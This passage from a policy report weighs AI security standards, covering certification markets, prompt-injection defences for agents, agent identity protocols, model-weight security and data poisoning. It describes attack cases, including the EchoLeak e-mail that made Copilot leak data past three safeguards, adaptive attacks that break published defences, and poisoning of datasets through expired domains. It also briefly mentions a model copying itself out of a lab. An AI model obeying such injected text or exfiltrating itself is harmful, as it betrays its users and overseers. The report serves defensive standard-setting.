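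Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certificate for ordinary security, shows what real demand from buyers looks like. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, access, software updates and malware protection. Between the 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 surveys, the share of large businesses that required it from suppliers rose from 10 to 26 per cent, and the share that held it rose from 21 to 35 per cent. The samples of large businesses are small (155 in the latest survey), but both increases are statistically significant. The increases don't prove that purchasing rules caused the rise in certificates, but businesses gave that explanation in interviews. One small firm was looking into the scheme "purely because clients are asking for it".

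Insurers also push companies towards Cyber Essentials. Almost half of British businesses have some insurance against cyber risks, and a charity told the interviewers that cover would be "prohibitively expensive" without the certificate. Insurance is a minor matter for AI so far, mentioned by only 2 per cent of the 150 businesses in DSIT's 2024 survey that had or planned AI security practices. None of the five Cyber Essentials controls deals with attacks on a model, so an insurer that relies on the certificate learns nothing about how a chatbot handles a prompt injection. One suggestion from the AI security providers was that insurers could demand AI safeguards as well. A standard could give insurers a list of safeguards to demand, but they would also need records of past losses to set a price, which a standard could not provide.

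### Exams for security staff

Certificates for people are developing faster than those for systems. ISC2, the non-profit organisation behind the widely held CISSP qualification, will run a pilot of its first AI security exam in December 2026, with the full version expected in early 2027. Poireault (2026), in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*, reports that it had no name as of October and that ISC2 wanted 3,000 volunteers for the pilot. The exam has six parts, on:

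- basic concepts;
- governance and compliance;
- data, privacy and models;
- architecture and access;
- operations and incident response;
- threats and testing.

Candidates need four years of paid experience in cybersecurity or an AI-related field, including at least two in cybersecurity, unless they already hold CISSP or one of several related qualifications.

ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, told Axios (*New credential aims to measure AI security skills*, 2026) that members wanted the exam and that industry had been asking for it. That is plausible, though ISC2 sells exams and so has its own reasons to offer a new one. A competitor, ISACA, offers a qualification for security managers, which O\*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)* describes as the industry's first of its kind. ISC2 was already adding AI to its older exams, and in April it published guidance on where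 the topic appears in them (ISC2, 2026).

Employers have shown some interest in AI qualifications. One small business told interviewers for the official survey that it would want the equivalent of an accountancy qualification for AI before letting it work on its spreadsheets. An exam can show that a person knows what data poisoning is, but as long as the standards leave open how much testing is enough, two qualified people could still give the retailer different answers.

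### Would standards improve this market?

The strongest market argument for standards is that buyers can't judge quality. A retailer can find free services and services that cost more than £50,000, which use different test methods, and most of the businesses DSIT surveyed in 2024 had no clear expectations of their AI suppliers. A standard would at least give them questions to ask. This matters most to companies without specialists, because only 15 per cent of British businesses formally review the security risks of their immediate suppliers, compared with 48 per cent of large ones.

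But buyers who know what to ask sometimes accept a product that falls short. One medium-sized firm told the official survey's interviewers that it bought a new customer database even after pointing out that the product didn't support a second login step. Standards change purchases when buyers are prepared to walk away, which is easier for large companies and governments than for a shop.

Small suppliers could gain if several large customers accepted the same certificate. The providers suggested that public buyers should require the British code in their tenders, as they already do with some other standards. But certificates take money and staff time, and small firms get fewer of them. Twelve per cent of small British businesses hold Cyber Essentials, against 35 per cent of large ones. Old equipment can also be an obstacle. One large manufacturer told the official survey's interviewers that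 its machines rely on old software that would not comply. DSIT concluded from its mapping survey that cost is unlikely to be a significant barrier for small organisations, since prices vary so widely. However, it had surveyed the sellers, and it did not report which kinds of service were free.

Standards can also entrench large suppliers. DSIT found that large AI security providers offer a broad range of services, while small ones typically offer one or two, most often penetration testing. If customers start to demand help with all 13 principles of the ETSI baseline, companies that can cover them all will have an advantage.

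A standard for a single product could help start-ups compete by giving them a common test to show that their filters catch more attacks than those bundled with large vendors' platforms. Somebody would have to pay to keep the attacks in that test up to date, or suppliers would soon tune their filters to pass it.

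## Prompt injection and AI agents: whether defences are ready to be standardised

Attack tests are hardest to keep up to date for prompt injection, and the need to do so is growing as standards bodies turn to AI agents. Half of the 18 projects that the ITU's new team for AI security received in June 2026 concern agents. A chatbot that obeys a hidden instruction may give a bad answer, but an agent can send emails, transfer money or delete files. Before a committee requires defences against prompt injection, it needs to know whether any of them work well enough.

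### Why the fix for databases does not carry over

Language models have no equivalent of the separation between instructions and data that protects databases from SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes this to how models work. They only predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, so a command in a product review can influence the prediction just as the retailer's instructions do. Developers can mark outside text as data or train the model to prioritise its owner's instructions. Both measures reduce the chance that an attack succeeds but don't eliminate it.

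He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check who is behind each request. A model cannot do this reliably, because it has to infer from the wording who is speaking. He advises assuming that attackers will sometimes confuse the model, and limiting the damage when they do.

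### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mail and their company's files. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal confidential information by sending one e-mail. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The e-mail looked like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it could retrieve the e-mail together with internal documents and follow the instructions, sending confidential details out of the company without anyone clicking on anything.

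Microsoft had three safeguards: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter for outside links, and a list of web addresses from which the software could load content. The researchers got past all of them. Microsoft corrected the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, announced it in June and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue. The US national vulnerability database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

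EchoLeak was possible because Copilot could read mail from strangers, read internal files and produce output that reached the outside world, all while answering one question. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content apart from internal documents, although Copilot would then sometimes miss relevant information. They also match each step of the attack to controls in NIST's existing catalogue, including least privilege and limits on where information may flow. Nobody had applied these controls strictly enough to Copilot, whose broad access to information was a selling point.

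### How often attacks succeed

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, gave agents 40 long software tasks, such as finding a bug or setting up a server. They hid instructions in material the agents would come across, including files and the output of other programs. The instructions covered 56 kinds of attack, from stealing passwords to creating an administrator's account. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without added defences, an average of 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded according to a language model that read the records, and 15.4 per cent according to software that checked the state of the computer afterwards.

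The models ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent on the first measure. Some are several years old, so the average is a poor guide to a current product. The gap between the two measures matters more to a standards committee, because the same runs could pass or fail a pass mark of 18 per cent depending on who marked them.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested five defences on a subset of cases where attacks were especially successful, working 58.2 per cent of the time with no defence. Filter models that screen text for danger, of the kind many suppliers sell, reduced this only to about 44 per cent. Adding warnings to the agent's instructions reduced it to 14.3 per cent, though some models then completed fewer of their real tasks.

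People can come up with attacks that a prepared list misses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, which usually meant that the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

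At a success rate of half a per cent, an attacker who made 139 independent attempts would more likely than not succeed at least once. Successes in the competition rose roughly linearly with attempts, so the contestants weren't running out of ideas. But they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which a real attacker seldom would. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

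### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence can do well in a published test because the attackers in the test knew nothing about it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the original reports had given attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

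| Defence | Attack success in a fixed test | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text, or repeating the user's request after it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known injections (Meta SecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
| Three commercial or open filters, including Google's Model Armor | Not comparable | Above 90% |
| A fourth filter, PIGuard | Not comparable | 71% |

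One of the three filters came from Protect AI, now owned by Palo Alto Networks. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power. They still consider filters useful against careless or unskilled attackers, so a retailer that buys one gets some protection. In a separate comparison on selected cases, an automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human contestants, as a group, succeeded in every case.

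Models have since improved much. When Google replayed attacks from the public competition against its recent Gemini models, fewer than 1 per cent worked, and some Claude models did equally well. In a Google DeepMind report from November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant the problem was solved.

They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wanted the model to take an action that was unrelated to the user's request and usually harmless. In one, an assistant that books tutoring sessions had to record somebody's blood pressure. Harmless aims expose a model that might refuse to steal a password because it has learned to recognise theft, but would still follow a stranger's instructions. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table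 gives the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

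Companies choose models with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because they are cheap and easy to adapt. These three resisted almost none of the attacks, and even the best model failed in a third of the scenarios.

The score also depended on the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios when the three Gemini Flash models ran the attacking agents, but it scored 87 per cent when it ran them itself. A laboratory that repeats the test next year with a stronger attacker will probably get a lower score for an unchanged product.

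These results are for bare models. Google switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, so its commercial products may resist attacks better. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, a different attacker, given 25 attempts at each scenario, succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios from an older benchmark.

### Limiting what the agent can do

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, limits what can happen when outside text fools a model. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take, such as "find the meeting notes, summarise them, send the summary to Julie". A second model reads the notes but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks which information came from outside. A sentence hidden in the notes therefore cannot add a step that sends them to somebody else, though it can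 still distort the summary.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the CaMeL defence in systems where one agent hands parts of a job to others. They adapted AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, set in an office, a bank, a messaging service and a travel agency. They tested each of five models on 949 cases that included an attack. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it.

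All the remaining successful attacks had the same cause. One agent copied text from an outside source into its instructions to the next agent, which treated the text as trusted because it came from another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues changed the design so that agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded after that. Each agent was secure on its own, so a certification scheme that examined agents one at a time would have missed the weakness.

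Attack success rates varied widely between models around the average of 12.9 per cent. Without CaMeL, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time, while none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to prompt injection. The experiment can therefore hardly show how much protection CaMeL adds to the newest models.

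On another benchmark, which has 112 professional tasks, the ordinary version of CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding separate channels between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest models. Most of the failures happened because the first model has to settle its plan before any model has read the data. For example, if meeting notes say that the budget is in a different file, an ordinary agent opens that file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss to shrink as models get better at planning, and their results mostly support this. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original design of CaMeL.

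Limits on an AI agent's actions do not help when the attacker only wants to change its answer. The applicant who hides a sentence in his CV to raise his score, for instance, achieves his aim while the recruitment tool does only its normal job, and CaMeL's fixed plan would run as intended.

### What an assessor could check

A fixed attack test is easy to write into a standard but soon loses its value. If a committee had adopted AgentDojo's attacks and required that none succeed, GPT-5.5 would now pass with no extra protection. Renewing the questions every month, as China's standard requires for content tests, stops a model from passing by memorising them, but it doesn't reproduce an attacker who studies one product and keeps trying. To do that, a test method would have to specify the attacker's strength, the number of attempts and whether the product's own defences are on.

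The public competition is the nearest thing to a renewed test. It ran six times between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. Its organiser, the security company Gray Swan, planned new scenarios for each round. But nobody can repeat a competition's results exactly, because the participants change. Automated attacks are also hard to reproduce, because most researchers withhold their attack software to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one automated attacker that was public and reproducible, and it succeeded in 2 of the 80 older scenarios. The European Commission wants harmonised standards to include reproducible tests, but the attacks that anyone can reproduce at present are weak.

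A public laboratory could keep strong attacks confidential and run them for everyone. The British and American AI security institutes already receive the full data from the competition. The results would depend on the laboratory's continuing work, and ideally someone other than the developers would fund it, since several developers now sponsor the competition that ranks their models.

Limits on an agent's powers are much easier to check. David C reports a rule from an online discussion between two software developers that while a model handles text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the retailer's chatbot, when reading a customer's message, could do only what the customer can do on the website, such as look up her own orders or request a return. An assessor could test this without the model by using the chatbot's account to request another customer's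 address from the order system and checking whether the system refuses. The result would still hold if the retailer switched models.

The rule can prevent an agent from doing its job. The purchasing assistant described earlier compares suppliers' price lists with rival offers, which it couldn't see if its privileges dropped to a supplier's. In such cases a company can require a person's approval before the agent sends anything externally. Approval works only if the person sees what the agent is about to do. Dziemian and colleagues showed that a hijacked agent can present an ordinary summary of its work, so a standard should require the software to display the recipient and the full message instead of the agent's description. An inspector can check the display but can't confirm that the purchasing manager will still be reading carefully by the fortieth request of the day.

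A standard could also specify logging, though existing advice conflicts. David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including everything the model reads and writes and its use of tools. An attacker will probably need several tries, so a series of failed calls may reveal the attack early. ETSI's guide to its baseline advises against keeping full prompts in most cases, to protect customers' privacy. The standard's writers would have to choose between these approaches or set different retention periods for different records.

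A logging standard would also have to specify who keeps the logs. In 2025 researchers found a flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT's research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers. The customer's own monitoring might therefore have shown nothing. A logging duty that applied only to the company using an agent would miss this kind of theft.

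### Protocols and identities

Several groups are already writing rules for how agents connect to other systems and prove their identity. Their documents vary considerably in authority.

| Document or project | Who runs it | What kind of text it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol | Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation | Specification, but optional |
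| Proposals on agent identity at the IETF | Individual engineers and working groups | Draft specifications |
| Focus group on trust and identity | ITU's Study Group 17 | Preparatory reports |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | Voluntary guidelines and research |
| Top 10 lists | OWASP | Advice |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for AI applications to connect to tools and data. If the retailer's order system offers an MCP server, any agent that supports the protocol can use the system without custom code. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and transferred it in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation gives the protocol a neutral legal home, but the protocol's maintainers continued to decide technical changes, without the national votes held at ISO or the government consultation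 at the ITU.

The authorisation rules in the protocol's November 2025 version build on OAuth, the system behind buttons such as "sign in with Google". An agent obtains a token, a digital pass that lets it act for a user within stated limits. The agent must name the server the token is for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. It must also not forward the token to other services. Two programmers can test these requirements in the same way, and the requirements prevent a badly built server from passing its users' access to another. But authorisation is optional for server owners, and the protocol only recommends that a person should be able to refuse a tool call.

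A valid token shows that the user allowed the agent to send mail, but not that the user wanted a particular email sent. If a hidden instruction makes the agent write to a competitor, the mail server receives a properly authorised request. MCP's rules can therefore keep an agent within its permissions but can't detect that someone has hijacked it.

Giving agents their own identities matters for the same reason as logging. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) points out that agents often use people's own credentials, so audit logs do not show whether the agent or the person acted. If the retailer's purchasing assistant logs in as the manager, someone investigating a leaked price will see only the manager's name. With a separate identity, the log would show that the assistant acted and for whom, and the retailer could cancel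 the assistant's access without locking out the manager.

Engineers at the IETF have proposed ways to extend OAuth and WIMSE, an existing project on identity for cloud software, to agents. Most such proposals begin as Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. A company that builds its product on a draft risks that no working group will adopt it.

The ITU's focus group has a broader scope, covering trust and identity for people as well as agents. Its chair is from Thales and its vice-chair from Huawei. Its first meeting was planned for November 2026 in Paris, with another alongside the ITU's main security meeting in January 2027 (ITU, 2026). A focus group prepares material for a study group, and only the study group can start the approval of a Recommendation. But Study Group 17 had already opened three projects on agent identity, including one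 on a common data format, at the June meeting where the focus group was announced. If the focus group recommends a different approach, those projects will have to change.

### NIST's consultation and the OWASP lists

In January 2026 NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it started a broader programme. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) aims to support industry-led standards, remove obstacles to open protocols, and do research into identity and security evaluation. NIST also published a concept paper on identity and authorisation. None of this is binding on companies, and NIST's planned control overlays for agents will also be voluntary.

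NIST received more than 80 substantive replies in March, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. The most common request was to extend NIST's existing frameworks to agents rather than start a new one. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, were among those who wanted at least one fixed safeguard outside the model. Many respondents also asked for separate agent identities, least privilege and the ability to reverse an agent's actions. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using legitimate access.

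Some of these requests match the respondents' products, but the experiments support them. Okta sells identity management and wants agents to have "first-class" digital identities, and CrowdStrike sells protection for them. Trade associations mostly asked for voluntary guidance, and one representing app developers warned NIST not to assume that every company has the resources of a large cloud provider. In NIST's own account, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that security worries are holding back the use of agents, and that ordinary security principles still apply but need adapting.

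OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes ranked lists of the main risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models ranked prompt injection first, and an updated edition came out in August 2026. *Response to NIST Request for Information* (Piller, 2026), a small company's submission, reports that a separate list for agents appeared in December 2025, with the hijacking of an agent's goals in first place. The lists are useful for training and for planning tests, but they contain no requirements, so an auditor could not verify a supplier's claim of "OWASP compliance".

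The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* rates OWASP's coverage of agents, supply chains and the system's life cycle as only partial. The assessment predates the 2026 list, and Cisco gave its own framework full marks on every point.

### Now or later

People who want standards soon can point to SQL injection. David C recalls that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases and few site owners had protected them. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building models into their software just as quickly, and adding separate identities or permission checks later would mean rebuilding connections that already work.

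Incompatible systems would cost money too. If the retailer's shipping company and its accounting supplier each invent their own agent identity, the retailer needs two sets of permissions and can't easily combine the logs. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, two industry coalitions, one for cybersecurity and one for digital identity, told NIST to develop standards early, revise them often and begin with identity.

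The argument for waiting is that defences have failed quickly. Suppose a committee had started work in 2024 on a requirement to mark all outside text as data, a defence that looked effective in fixed tests. At ISO's normal pace, the standard could have appeared in 2027, two years after Nasr and colleagues broke that defence more than 95 per cent of the time. Suppliers would then have to pay auditors to confirm that they used the defence, and buyers might take the certificate as proof of safety. Even CaMeL, which doesn't rely on spotting attacks, had a gap that became visible only when agents began to give each other work.

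This is a strong objection to prescribing a particular way of making models resist prompt injection, or setting a pass mark for resistance. It applies much less to requirements on identity, permissions, approval screens and logs, which an assessor can check even as attacks change. Those requirements will still need revision, particularly for groups of agents. The repaired version of CaMeL covers only arrangements in which each agent takes instructions from a single other agent, and companies are already building looser arrangements.

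A formal body standardising how agents connect to tools and data would do better to build on MCP than to write a rival, which would create the incompatibility that early standards are supposed to prevent. The new text should refer to MCP's authorisation rules, make them compulsory for systems that handle money or personal data, and add the approval and logging duties that are only recommended in MCP or missing from it. ISO and IEC could issue it as a technical specification, which would be quicker than a full standard.

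## Protecting model weights, components and computing platforms

Theft of model weights, tampering with downloaded components and leaks between customers who share a computer all resemble problems that security engineers have worked on for decades. Requirements in these areas are therefore easier to write and test than defences against prompt injection. An assessor can easily check whether a server lets an unauthorised user copy a file, while a language model's reaction to a hidden instruction is hard to predict. Writing and testing the requirements becomes much harder when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, or when the tampering happened in the training data.

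### RAND's five security levels

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters and monitoring its maker put around it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels for companies that build the most advanced models. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, estimates which attackers could manage each, and matches protective measures to those attackers.

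| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
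| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND preferred fixed levels because general frameworks, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, let each organisation decide how much security it needs. That is reasonable for a company that mainly risks its own money, but the theft of a dangerous model could harm other people.

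RAND describes the levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and the experts' answers suggest that only part of the scheme is ready to become one. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

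The upper levels are also hard to verify. An assessor can check that the weights are only on approved servers, but can't realistically simulate an attack by a leading intelligence agency. Past incidents are little help. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of such operations they knew of had never become public.

The techniques that make models better are also worth stealing, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to cover them. An employee can pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation, so the main protection is to limit how much each person knows. At the highest security levels, this could mean restrictions on travel, remote work and communication, which few researchers would welcome.

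### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI laboratories, data centre companies and government, has since published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

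The draft describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 specialists whose expertise is years ahead of public research. They can work for years, spend up to $1 billion and use a state's infrastructure. Their target is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, which alone would make its models worth stealing.

The SL5 draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of controls, and covers only measures that take years to prepare. The catalogue leaves blanks for organisations to fill in. For example, one control requires organisations to use a variety of technologies for components they choose. The draft fills this blank with the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, and requires at least two in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

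Some requirements come from outside the catalogue, such as construction rules based on those for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. The walls must block radio signals, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Companies would sort staff into five levels of sensitivity and vet them more thoroughly at each higher level. AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models, must reject unsigned code and prevent the host computer from accessing their memory.

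The weights would be in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network in a single building. A physical limit on the data leaving the enclave would make theft too slow even if the intruders got past everything else. The draft leaves each company to choose the limit, but simple arithmetic shows the trade-off. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, and each user of the model receives 20 tokens a second, at about four bytes each:

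| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Users the model can serve at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 125 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 12,500 |
| 80 megabytes a second | 3.5 hours | 1,000,000 |

A limit on outgoing data that is low enough to stop a thief would therefore suit a laboratory whose model mostly does research for a few hundred staff, but not a public chatbot. Larger models allow a higher limit, and the company can send less data by giving users only final answers, without the intermediate reasoning. Some of RAND's experts had already called such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

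Thiergart and colleagues are candid about what they don't know how to do:

- **Screening data.** All outside data must stay in a separate staging area until it passes checks for poisoning and other attacks. But reliable detection "remains an open research problem", and the best methods available do not stop sophisticated attackers.
- **Vetting staff.** Private companies may be unable to investigate employees thoroughly enough without the government's help.
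- **Training across several sites.** Enclaves may not connect to each other over a network, so large transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. This may make it impossible to train one model in several places.
- **Buying suitable chips.** In NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host computer's main processor, and commercial products generally don't claim to resist physical attack.

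The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against it to later versions.

### What developers say about their own security

Leading developers publish policies, but rarely with enough detail for outsiders to place the developers on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the SL5 draft's lead author said that the laboratories' actual levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". She said weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

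Anthropic applies its own standard, ASL-3. The controls it planned in October 2024 included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, granting access temporarily rather than permanently, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which is meant to stop insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the threats ASL-3 had to withstand. thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* interprets the rewritten policy of February 2026 as covering insider threats again.

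In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised the security level it recommends for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. The level is now "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article. It builds on RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, whom RAND assigns to SL3. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to accept a lower level if that level matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities. If every developer used that test, they could all meet it with weak security.

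The main objection to going further is cost, particularly for a company that goes first. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic no longer requires itself to reach SL4 alone and now recommends it for the whole industry. The company argues that it would fall behind less careful rivals if it paid for such measures alone. It adds that its old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since doing so triggered the expense. Google DeepMind similarly holds that some safeguards greatly reduce risk only if every relevant company adopts them.

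This argument has some merit, because a thief who can't steal one company's model may take a similar one from a competitor. It is weakest for the company with the best model, since the thief can't find an equal elsewhere. Williams and Freund accept much of Anthropic's reasoning but point out that it supports regulation, which they think the company should push for harder.

### A downloaded model on its way into a product

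Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples stops renting a model and downloads an open-weight one, meaning a model whose weights anyone may copy. The retailer doesn't have to keep those weights secret because they are already public, but it does have to know that nobody has altered them. If it then fine-tunes the model on customer conversations, it has to protect the new weights, because they may reveal private details.

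The download is a folder containing the weights, settings and sometimes program code. The retailer adds software libraries to run the model, and perhaps add-ons that let it perform tasks. Any of these can carry an attack. The security company Koi.ai found that 824 of about 10,700 add-ons on ClawHub, a marketplace for AI agents, were malicious (nearly 8 per cent), according to a public comment by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank (FDD (2026)). The add-ons looked harmless but gave their makers access to everything the agent could reach.

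| What an attacker changes | Would the publisher's signature reveal it? | Would a bill of materials help? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, on the download site | Yes | Only if it includes a trustworthy hash |
| Code supplied with the model | Yes, if the signature covers the whole folder | Only if it includes a trustworthy hash |
| An outside software library | No | Yes, if it lists a version with a known flaw |
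| Data used to train the original model | No | It can show which datasets went in, but not whether they were clean |
| The retailer's own fine-tuning data | No | The same |

To sign a model, the publisher combines the hash of its files with a secret key. The recipient computes the hash again from the files it received and uses the publisher's public key to check it against the signature. If someone has changed even one number in the weights, the check fails. A signature is safer than the published hashes that ETSI's baseline requires, because an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the files and their hashes.

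A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these files. The retailer still has to check that the key belongs to the publisher and that nobody has stolen it. The signature no longer matches once the retailer fine-tunes the model or compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, so the retailer should then sign the new version with its own key and record which original it came from. Many companies download compressed copies made by third parties, which the original publisher's signature does not cover.

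The technology for signing models is fairly mature. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, a project of the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a signing tool whose signature covers every file in a model's folder. NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue the same year. A standards committee could require publishers to sign models and buyers to check the signatures. An assessor could test both requirements by altering a file and seeing whether the buyer's system rejects it.

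Bills of materials also have established formats. SPDX, another Linux Foundation project, became an ISO/IEC standard for software in 2021 and added fields for AI models and datasets in 2024. CycloneDX, which began at OWASP, has covered machine learning models since 2023, and the standards body Ecma International adopted it in 2024. Both can record a model's supplier, version, architecture, licence and training datasets. A new standard could use these existing formats, but it would have to specify which fields publishers must fill in and how precisely, since an entry such as "public web data" would be of little use.

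There is more evidence that component inventories and origin records are used for ordinary software than for models. Anthropic's 2024 plans, for example, included an automated inventory of its software components and a rule that software packages must carry records of their origin. These measures help the retailer's engineers find a faulty library, but the engineers have no comparable way to find a faulty dataset.

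### Why records cannot prove that data are clean

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that a developer can accurately record which dataset it used and still have downloaded poisoned images. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. Some of the domain names expire after the list is made, and anyone can then buy them and put up different pictures. The researchers calculated that in 2022 they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, and earlier experiments had shown that such a share could be enough to plant a backdoor in an image model.

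The team showed that the attack was possible without poisoning anyone's model. A bill of materials listing "LAION-400M" would have been equally correct for a clean copy and a poisoned one. Recording a hash of every image when the list is compiled would expose a later swap. But checking images against those hashes would also reject pictures that a website had only resized, and it wouldn't catch images that were malicious from the start.

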